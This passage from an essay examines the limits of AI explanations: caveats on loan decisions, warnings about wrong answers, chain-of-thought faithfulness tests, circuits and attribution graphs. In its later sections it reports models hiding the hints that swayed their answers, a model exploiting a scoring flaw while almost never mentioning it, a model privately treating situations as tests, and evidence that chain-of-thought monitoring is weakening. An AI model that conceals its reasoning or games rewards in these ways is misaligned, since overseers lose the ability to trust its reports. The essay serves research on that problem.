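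As evidence, the EDPS cites an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants. Their choices became significantly less accurate when they received wrong recommendations with simple, easily understood explanations. Wrong recommendations can lower accuracy by themselves, so this is weaker evidence against the explanations than it first appears. Later in the same report, the EDPS still recommends that systems be explainable. Its two 2025 publications are compatible, but an official who read only the guidance would learn that LIME and SHAP reduce misinterpretation without learning that they can also cause it.

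Publishing correct information may not protect an organisation that gives misleading information elsewhere. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. A bank that gives a misleading explanation for a refusal should not count on caveats on another page as a defence.

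### Why a complete list would not work

If one caveat helps, the bank might try listing everything its explanation omits. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, argue that this is impractical. (Xuan also led the quiz on health predictions, in which most people failed to notice what an explanation left open.)

A list of everything the bank's letter omits would soon be far longer than the letter. A feature attribution does not show how features interact. With six features there are 15 pairs that might interact, and with 30 features there are 435. The list would also have to include larger groups of features, other applicants, and values the bank did not test.

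People would also have to read the list and apply it. Participants in the music study still assumed that the system used other information, even though they had the full list of features on the table and a researcher beside them. An applicant reading a refusal letter at home will probably be less careful. Moving the caveats to a second layer would help only if she opened that layer.

Xuan and colleagues add two objections that would apply even to a short list. A caveat can stop someone from drawing a false conclusion, but it doesn't supply the true one, so the reader understands the model no better. Caveats may also put people off using explanations at all.

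These are good arguments against a complete list of caveats, but not against a few well-chosen ones. Xuan and colleagues give an example themselves. A doctor who sees which measurements mattered to one patient's diabetes prediction is also told that the explanation applies only to this patient and does not make glucose the most important factor in every case. This is much better than "explanations may be incomplete", because it names a specific false conclusion that doctors might draw. To choose such caveats, the bank would need to know which mistakes its applicants make. It could find out by giving a few dozen people the letter and a short quiz that includes questions the letter does not answer.

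### Adding a second explanation

Instead of warning readers about a gap, the bank could fill it. Xuan and colleagues propose pairing explanations so that each supplies something the other lacks. They give four criteria for the second explanation. It should contain something new, it can be more general or more detailed than the first, it should not repeat much, and it should share enough context for readers to connect the two. They judge several pairs this way:

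| Pair | Their view | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual and local feature attribution | Good | One shows what to change, and the other shows what contributed to this result. |
| Local feature attribution and statistics on the whole population | Good | Readers can see whether the person's values are unusual. |
| Counterfactual and decision rules | Too similar | Both show which values lead to which result. |
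| Counterfactual and global feature importance | Too far apart | One concerns a single person and the other concerns everybody, so readers may not manage to connect them. |

They also propose three measures. Information richness is how much understandable information about the model an explanation contains. Mutual information is the amount that two explanations share, which should be low but not zero. Information gain is what the second explanation adds to the first:

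information gain = richness of the second explanation − information shared with the first

Suppose the bank's counterfactual has a richness of 3, a chart of the applicant's contributions has a richness of 5, and they share 2. Adding the chart gives a gain of 3. A global importance chart that also has a richness of 5 but shares nothing with the counterfactual would give a gain of 5. Xuan and colleagues would still consider it the worse chart to pair with the counterfactual, so the aim is not to maximize the gain.

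The names come from information theory, where such quantities have exact definitions, but here the definitions are rough. Xuan and colleagues suggest basing richness on things like the number of features, the length of the explanation and the number of new concepts, without fixing a unit or a formula. They also expect richness to grow more slowly as an explanation gets longer, because readers take in less of each addition. More importantly, none of the three measures shows whether the new information corrects a mistake that readers would otherwise make, so that has to be tested with people.

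The earlier quiz provides the best argument for pairing counterfactuals with feature attributions. Many people who saw a counterfactual wrongly thought it showed which factors mattered most, which is what a feature attribution shows. Xuan and colleagues give the example of a patient who is predicted to have a heart attack. The attribution shows that cholesterol contributed most, so the patient might think that lowering cholesterol alone would change the prediction. The counterfactual shows that lower blood pressure and more exercise would together change it, but without the attribution, the patient might conclude that cholesterol hardly mattered.

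But neither explanation shows that these changes would prevent a heart attack, since both describe only the model's prediction.

The loan applicant would have a similar problem. If the bank gave her both the $14,000 counterfactual and the chart of her SHAP values, she would know more about why it refused her, but not whether a higher income and two more years of age could undo the benefit of saving. The chart might even strengthen her belief that they could not, since her age counted slightly in her favour. The two explanations together would not correct her original mistake, which one sentence of the limitation statement addresses directly.

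An attribution added to correct a misreading may itself be wrong. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can give opposite answers about whether a feature counted for or against someone.

Xuan and colleagues have not tested their pairs of explanations on people. They plan to test whether pairs reduce misconceptions more than a plain statement of each explanation's limits, and whether the extra material reduces trust or overloads readers. Until someone runs that comparison, the only support for pairs is the quiz results and reasoning about what each explanation omits.

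### Do warnings change what people do?

Far more research concerns warnings about wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed studies of people who use AI advisers for tasks such as choosing a car or answering a medical question. They were interested in hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers from a language model. They distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. A warning can make people doubt an answer without leading them to check it, and those who do check may miss the error and still rely on the answer.

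In one randomised trial, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" had no detectable effect on how much medical students followed ChatGPT's advice when making diagnoses. This is not very surprising, since most of them presumably already knew that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and the notice did not help them find any.

In another experiment, people received a warning meant to discredit AI as a source before they read AI-generated misinformation. The warning made them more sceptical of AI in general, but it did not significantly reduce the influence of the specific false claims they read. It would have seemed successful if the experiment had measured only trust in AI. Article 14's requirement that overseers "remain aware" of automation bias could fail in the same way, since people can know that AI misleads others and still believe the answer it gives them.

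Even doubting a wrong answer may not stop people from accepting it. In a study of 77 people using an AI assistant with some misinformation planted in its answers, accepting the misinformation despite hesitating was one of the habits typical of those who over-relied most.

The most direct comparison of remedies involved 400 people, who answered law-school reasoning questions or estimated quantities from images. The researchers tested a disclaimer that stayed on the screen, highlighting on words where the model's uncertainty was high, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. According to Blanchard and colleagues, each reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the experiment, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance. Some groups became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting advice.

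A notice that appears with every answer cannot help people tell right answers from wrong ones, because it is the same for both. At best, it makes them check more often, and the result then depends on whether they can find the errors.

Notices that vary with the answer have worked better. When Steyvers and colleagues worded language models' explanations to match the models' internal confidence, readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which longer explanations had not helped them do. The red warning in the apartment experiments, which appeared only for an unusual apartment, also helped. In Warren and colleagues' fact-checking study, however, explaining why the AI was uncertain had no clear effect on how many wrong verdicts people accepted.

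Another option is to describe where a system tends to fail. Cabrera and colleagues gave people such descriptions for AI systems in three domains, and Blanchard and colleagues report that the descriptions improved both error detection and appropriate reliance. This is the best evidence for telling a loan officer something like "the model cannot see savings at other banks".

The evidence for specific notices is still limited, as Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge. All 18 studies in their table examined reliance, but only six examined whether people checked answers, and only two whether people doubted them. When a notice fails, researchers therefore often can't tell whether people ignored it, believed it but did nothing, or checked and missed the error. None of the studies compared error-prone topics with safer ones in the same experiment, so it is also unclear whether people become more careful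 when they know a topic is risky.

These studies are about whether people accept false answers, not whether they misread explanations. Someone could read "the model cannot see savings at other banks", correctly handle every file where this matters, and still mistakenly believe that SHAP values show what an applicant should change.

### Better judgement or just less trust?

A warning that makes people reject more incorrect advice can still leave them worse off if it also makes them reject more correct advice. For example, Ben, the loan officer, accepts 70 of the model's 80 correct recommendations and 10 of its 20 incorrect ones.

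Suppose a general warning makes him accept 10 percentage points less of everything. Among the 20 wrong recommendations he now accepts two fewer, but among the 80 right ones he accepts eight fewer. If *p* is the share of advice that is right, and *d* is the drop in acceptance, then for a yes-or-no decision:

change in accuracy = (1 − *p*) × *d* − *p* × *d*

When *p* is 0.8 and *d* is 10 points, accuracy falls by six points. A drop in trust that is the same for all advice lowers accuracy whenever the advice is right more than half the time.

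Now suppose the bank tells Ben that the model is unreliable for people with savings elsewhere. There are 28 such applicants, and the model is wrong about 12 of them. What happens next depends on whether he can look up those savings. (All of these figures are invented.)

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 70 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80 |
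| General warning, 10 points less of everything | 62 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 74 |
| Specific warning, and he checks the 28 files and gets them right | 72 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 88 |
| Specific warning, and he rejects the model's advice on all 28 | 56 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 72 |

Over-reliance is 4 of 20 in both specific-warning rows, but the rows differ by 16 correct decisions. A study that reported only how much wrong advice people accepted would rate them equally. The model is correct for 16 of the 28 applicants, so an officer who distrusts it for the whole group does worse than one who never saw the warning. The warning helps only if the bank gives Ben the applicants' statements from other banks and enough time to read them.

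## What changes when a language model is being explained?

The bank could warn Ben about savings at other banks because it had a list of everything its model receives. A language model that reads a whole application file, with payslips, letters and an officer's notes, has no such list, since any phrase in the file might affect the answer. People explain these models in two main ways. The model can write out its reasoning step by step before it answers, called a chain of thought, or researchers can study its internal calculations and describe what they find.

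### Planting a hint

Nobody knows everything that affected a language model's answer, so researchers can't measure what share of those influences the chain of thought covers. But they can add one influence themselves and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a chain of thought that never mentions the hint has left out something that affected the answer.

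Suppose a language model approves 100 loan applications. The bank runs them again with a note that the branch manager would refuse, and the model now refuses 30. Its reasoning mentions the manager in 6 of those 30, or 20%. Language models can also change their answers for no visible reason, so the bank reruns the original files without the note, and 5 of them turn into refusals anyway. The note therefore accounts for only about 25 refusals, and the rate is nearer 24%. (These figures are invented.)

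Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of test for chains of thought in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. For one hint, they reordered the options in the example questions so that the right answer was always (A), which made the models choose (A) more often. Their hints lowered accuracy on 13 sets of reasoning problems by as much as 36%.

The models gave reasons for their new answers that had nothing to do with the hints. One question was whether the footballer Wayne Rooney could plausibly have "shot from outside the eighteen". Without the hint, the model correctly explained that this happens in soccer, but with the hint, its explanation was that the phrase probably came from American football or golf. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations of answers that a hint had swayed, and only one mentioned the hint.

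Those models (GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0) came before reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested two of these using six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning 25% of the time and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time.

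They also trained a model in six settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw in over 99% of cases, but in five of the settings it mentioned doing so in under 2%.

### What a low rate means

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to this use of hints in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, titled in response to Barez and colleagues' paper. They argue that no text can include everything that affected an answer, so a missing hint shows that the reasoning is incomplete, not that what it contains is false. They are right that the hint test measures only completeness, not correctness. But if the model refused an applicant because of the branch manager's note, she would not learn why from an explanation that left out the note, even if the reasons it gave were accurate.

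Testing correctness requires a different experiment. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them, then checked whether the final answer changed. If the answer stays the same whatever the reasoning contains, the model probably did not depend on that reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* proposes a way to check whether such measures are reliable.

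The result also depends on the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) reports, as its title indicates, that faithfulness varies with where a cue about someone's preference appears and how the model receives it. The 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an average over six hints, and the same model could score much higher or lower with others.

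Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 are now old, but evidence on newer models suggests that they can leave more of their reasoning unwritten and still get the answer right. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less useful for monitoring the model than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These findings are not hint rates, so they can't be compared with the 25%.

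OpenAI researchers expect this to continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), they measured how well models solve problems without a chain of thought, and how well models can control what they write when they use one. Models that were better at predicting text were also better at solving problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text from other models could both increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The researchers call these measures imperfect, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

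### Why long reasoning can still be incomplete

In Chen, Benton and colleagues' tests, chains of thought were longer on average when they omitted the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's averaged about 2,060 tokens (words or parts of words) when they omitted it and 1,440 when they mentioned it, and DeepSeek R1's followed the same pattern. Harder questions may explain some of the difference, since they need longer reasoning and the models also mentioned hints less often on them. Even so, readers can't take length as a sign that nothing is missing.

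A language model does a great deal of calculation for every word it produces, and the text contains only the word. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some parts of the model estimated the size of the answer, while others calculated that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95. When the same team asked the model how it had done the sum, in the companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, it described the method children learn at school, adding the last digits and carrying the one.

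The model had presumably learned that description from human texts about arithmetic, and learned to add in some other way. Its explanation was fluent and described a valid method of addition, so someone who checked every step would find no error, even though the model had used a different method.

Training can also reward omissions. If developers reward a model only for right answers, reasoning that omits a hint gets the same reward as reasoning that mentions it, provided the answer is the same. Developers could reward the model for mentioning such influences, but only if they know what they were.

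### Six ways to show the reasoning

Chains of thought can also differ in layout. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats in a study of 50 people recruited through announcements in university classes. GPT-5 produced all the reasoning for the arithmetic problems, factual questions and logic puzzles. The researchers kept only the 27 of 140 problems for which all six formats led to the right answer.

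They then planted one mistake in some of the reasoning, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, and asked participants to find the step with the mistake.

| Format | What the reader sees | People who liked it best | Planted mistakes located | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard answer | An answer without worked reasoning | 3 | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plain chain of thought | One step after another | 11 | 95.5% | 7.7% |
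| Self-consistency | Reasoning for the commonest of several answers, and how often they agreed | 0 | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan-and-Solve | A plan, then the steps that carry it out | 13 | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Least-to-Most | Smaller problems, solved in order | 11 | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| Buffer of Thoughts | A general template, then its use on this problem | 7 | 52.2% | 17.4% |

(A false alarm means that someone reported a mistake in reasoning that had none. Five people did not choose any of the formats as their favourite.)

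Plan-and-Solve was the most popular format, but people who used it found only 57.1% of the planted mistakes, compared with 95.5% for the plain chain of thought. Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured formats although simpler ones help them more. The gap in mistakes found is large, but other parts of the conclusion are weaker because Plan-and-Solve won by only two votes and people found 90.5% of the mistakes in Least-to-Most, which is also highly structured.

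The false-alarm rates come from very few judgements. Each participant judged each format once in this task, and only some of the reasoning they judged was free of mistakes. The 7.7% and 20.8% match two false alarms in 26 and five in 24, so a difference of three answers could account for the gap. The formats also had different mixes of mistakes, because the researchers planted mistakes in the factual questions for only two of the formats.

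The plain chain of thought also scored highest when people rated how much they would rely on the reasoning (4.04 out of 5) and how easy it was to understand (4.12). When asked at the end which format best supported critical evaluation, people most often chose Least-to-Most, which had the highest rate of false alarms. In this study, the ratings people gave while using a format were therefore a better guide than their final choice.

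None of this shows whether any format helps people notice an omission. A careful reader can find a planted mistake because it is on the page. But if a model refuses an applicant because of the branch manager's note, and its explanation leaves out the note and gives five sound steps about her debts, the reader has no faulty step to find.

### Testing a circuit

Researchers have to look inside the model to discover what the text leaves out. They often look for a circuit, a part of the network that they think carries out a particular task. In the well-known paper *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their circuit contained 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, components that move information from one word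 to another.

They proposed three tests of whether a circuit is a good explanation. If M is the whole model, C is the circuit, and F is the score on the task, the tests are:

- **Faithfulness:** |F(C) − F(M)| is small. In their words, which *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* quotes, the circuit "can perform the task as well as the whole model".
- **Completeness:** |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| is small for every set K of the circuit's parts. The circuit and the model should still match after researchers remove the same parts from both.
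- **Minimality:** for every part of the circuit, there is some set K such that removing that part along with K lowers the circuit's score much more than removing K alone.

The tests differ most when a model has spare parts. Suppose head A copies the right name into the answer, and head B takes over whenever A fails. If both fail, the model guesses between the two names. (The scores are invented.)

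| Heads removed | Whole model | Circuit with A alone | Circuit with A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| A | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| A and B | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The circuit with A alone is faithful, since it scores as well as the whole model. But it isn't complete, because removing A breaks the circuit without lowering the model's performance. Someone who trusted this circuit would wrongly expect disabling A to stop the behaviour. The larger circuit, which adds B, is complete. B belongs in it because removing B makes a large difference once A is gone.

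GPT-2 small has backup heads of this sort. Wang and colleagues found that a simpler circuit could be faithful without being complete. When they deliberately searched for bad cases, they found sets of heads for which even their full circuit behaved very differently from the model. With 26 heads there are about 67 million possible sets, so researchers can test only a fraction of them.

Backups also make circuits hard to find. If researchers break one part at a time, neither A nor B will seem to matter, because the model never needs both. If they start from a broken model and repair one part at a time, they will find A and B but miss parts that only work together. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) combines the two approaches and reports that either-or connections typically link backup paths.

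Minimality is a form of compactness, but it doesn't measure how hard the circuit is to understand. A circuit passes if every part matters, whether it has 26 parts or 26,000. All three tests also involve removing parts of the network, which raises the same difficulty as deleting inputs from a credit model. Ameisen and colleagues cite work by Miller and colleagues, who found that seemingly minor changes to how the other parts were removed greatly changed measures of a circuit's faithfulness.

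### How much does an attribution graph cover?

Wang and colleagues explained one narrow skill of a small model. Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, wanted a method that could explain any single output of a much larger one. They trained a second network to imitate many of the original model's calculations using "features", units that each respond to something a person can usually recognise, such as the name of a game. This second network is a kind of surrogate, so, as with other surrogates, we need to ask how well it matches the original.

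The team's largest surrogate for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts. The team left out prompts that the original got wrong or that were easy for it, so the rate on ordinary text would probably differ.

To study a single prompt, the researchers add corrections for everything the surrogate gets wrong. Its output then matches the model's exactly, but only because of these corrections. They draw the result as an attribution graph, which traces how the words in the prompt activate features, how those features activate others, and how the final features produce the output. The corrections appear in the graph as "error nodes", which affect the output, but nobody can interpret them.

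Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of readable parts. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt rather than to an error node. The completeness score is the average share of each node's direct inputs that is readable, with more weight on nodes that affect the output more.

Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from a feature and 20% from an error node. The feature gets half its input from the prompt and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The completeness score is higher:

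completeness = (1 × 80% + 0.8 × 50%) ÷ (1 + 0.8) = 67%

The output has a weight of 1, and the feature has a weight of 0.8 because it supplies 80% of the output's input. Completeness gives partial credit for each readable link, while replacement counts only chains readable from end to end.

Ameisen and colleagues compare a graph made with their new method to one made with an older method for the same prompt. The completeness scores were almost the same, at 0.80 for the new method and 0.78 for the older one, but the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. Someone who saw only the completeness scores would have missed the new method's main advantage. Even in the better graph, 39% of the influence on the output came from error nodes.

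These graphs are too large to read, so the team removes the less important nodes and counts what they removed as error. For one prompt about an acronym, they show what this costs:

| Nodes left in the graph | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

This is the same trade-off between compactness and completeness that the bank faced with its letter. The diagrams in the paper are even shorter. The researchers grouped similar features by hand, chose the parts they considered most interesting, and left out some that were necessary but "boring". They chose not to calculate scores for these diagrams, so the versions that are easiest to read, and that most readers will remember, have no measure of completeness.

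As with any surrogate, high scores would not show that a graph is correct. The team tested correctness separately, by suppressing features in the original model and checking whether the effects matched the graph's predictions. The predicted influence of one feature on another correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect. In a related test, the surrogate and the original model responded similarly to such changes one layer later, but their responses diverged quickly over further layers. A graph that is reliable about a single link may therefore still be unreliable about a long chain of them.

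### What the scores do not count

Ameisen and colleagues list several limitations, with examples of prompts for which their method fails.

| Limitation | Example |
|---|---|
| The graph does not explain attention, meaning how the model chooses which earlier words to use. | Asked when the Second World War ended, the model picks "(B) 1945". The graph shows that the model had marked (B) as correct, but not how it knew. |
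| Error nodes can hide the whole process. | The model refuses a request for malware with scrambled spelling. Almost every node for the scrambled words is an error node. |
| The graph shows only active features. | A model may invent an answer because something switched off its "can't answer" features. By default, the graph leaves these out. |
| Features may be too specific. | Twelve prompts all led the model to write "during", but no single feature was active for all twelve. |

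The two scores count error nodes, so they would reveal a problem with the malware request but not with the question about the war. The method takes the model's attention as given, so the step missing from the war question doesn't appear as an error. A graph that skips the most interesting part of the calculation could therefore still get a high score.

In the companion paper, the researchers estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure is more useful to anyone hoping to explain a particular answer, although the researchers themselves judged which insights were satisfying.

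### How researchers misread their own explanations

The researchers who read these explanations know more about machine learning than most loan applicants, but they make some of the same mistakes. To find out what a feature or neuron represents, they usually look at the texts that activate it most strongly and give it a short label. The label then stands for the feature in later diagrams.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied neurons in BERT, an early language model. The sentences that most strongly activated a neuron often seemed to share a simple theme, but in a different collection of texts, the same neuron could seem to represent something else. Each list of examples was accurate, and the mistake was to assume that the theme would hold for texts outside the collection.

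Ameisen and colleagues found similar mistakes in their own work. Addition is simple enough to test a feature on every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, so they could compare their labels with what the features did. They had labelled one feature as responding to sums that end in 5, because of the text that followed its activations in their examples, but it responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. It would respond to 36 + 59 but not to 32 + 53, although both sums end in 5.

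The researchers also found it hard to tell whether a feature responded only to certain numbers or whether those numbers were just common in their data. They could check addition features against a complete table of sums, but no such table exists for a feature labelled "harmful request", and they expect labels in such areas to be worse.

Researchers can also mistake an orderly network for a disorderly one. They found a neuron in an image-recognition model that reacted to both car fronts and cats' faces, and they took such neurons as a sign that networks pack unrelated ideas together. This is a large part of why they train surrogates instead of studying neurons directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence, its most famous, and blames ordinary problems in that model's design and weak tools for examining it. After improvements to the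 design, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

If Cammarata is right, researchers could avoid some of the errors that surrogates introduce. But he presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and "easy to interpret" is a judgement about how a neuron looks to a person. Bolukbasi and colleagues' neurons also looked easy to interpret. Predicting how each neuron responds to images that weren't used to label it would be a stronger test.

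### Turning internal activity into text

The two best-known industry teams in this field no longer aim mainly for a full account of a model. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could make measurable progress. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic towards work that can improve safety within about 18 months. He reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable.

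Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced one such tool, the natural language autoencoder. Its two parts both start as copies of the language model under study. The first turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a written description. The second estimates the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both parts for how closely the estimates match the original numbers.

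When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions indicated that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without writing this anywhere, so reading its chain of thought could not have revealed it.

The reward measures a kind of completeness, because a description that omits too much won't let the second part recover the numbers. But as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret. A false sentence doesn't lower the reward if the second part has learned to ignore it or to treat it as a code for something else. The researchers found that the descriptions became more informative during training, so they are unlikely to be purely a code, but a mostly accurate description could still contain an invented detail.

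Another tool, the Jacobian lens, lists words for the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report early results from an improved version in *Circuits Updates*. The original averaged over many positions in a text, some of which were noisy enough to spoil the result. The new version mostly discards the noisy positions, then filters out spurious words. In their tests, it was better at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. The filtering also makes the list look cleaner, so a reader who sees five sensible words may not realise that the tool produced others and removed them.

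Text is much easier to read than a graph with 55 nodes, but that could also make it easier to over-trust. In several experiments with language-model explanations, fluent reasons led people to accept more wrong answers. An investigator who reads "the model suspects a test" could be persuaded in the same way, particularly if they already suspected it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings about Claude with other methods, such as changing the prompt to see whether the behaviour changed. Anthropic already monitors its public models partly with monitors based on tools of this kind, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
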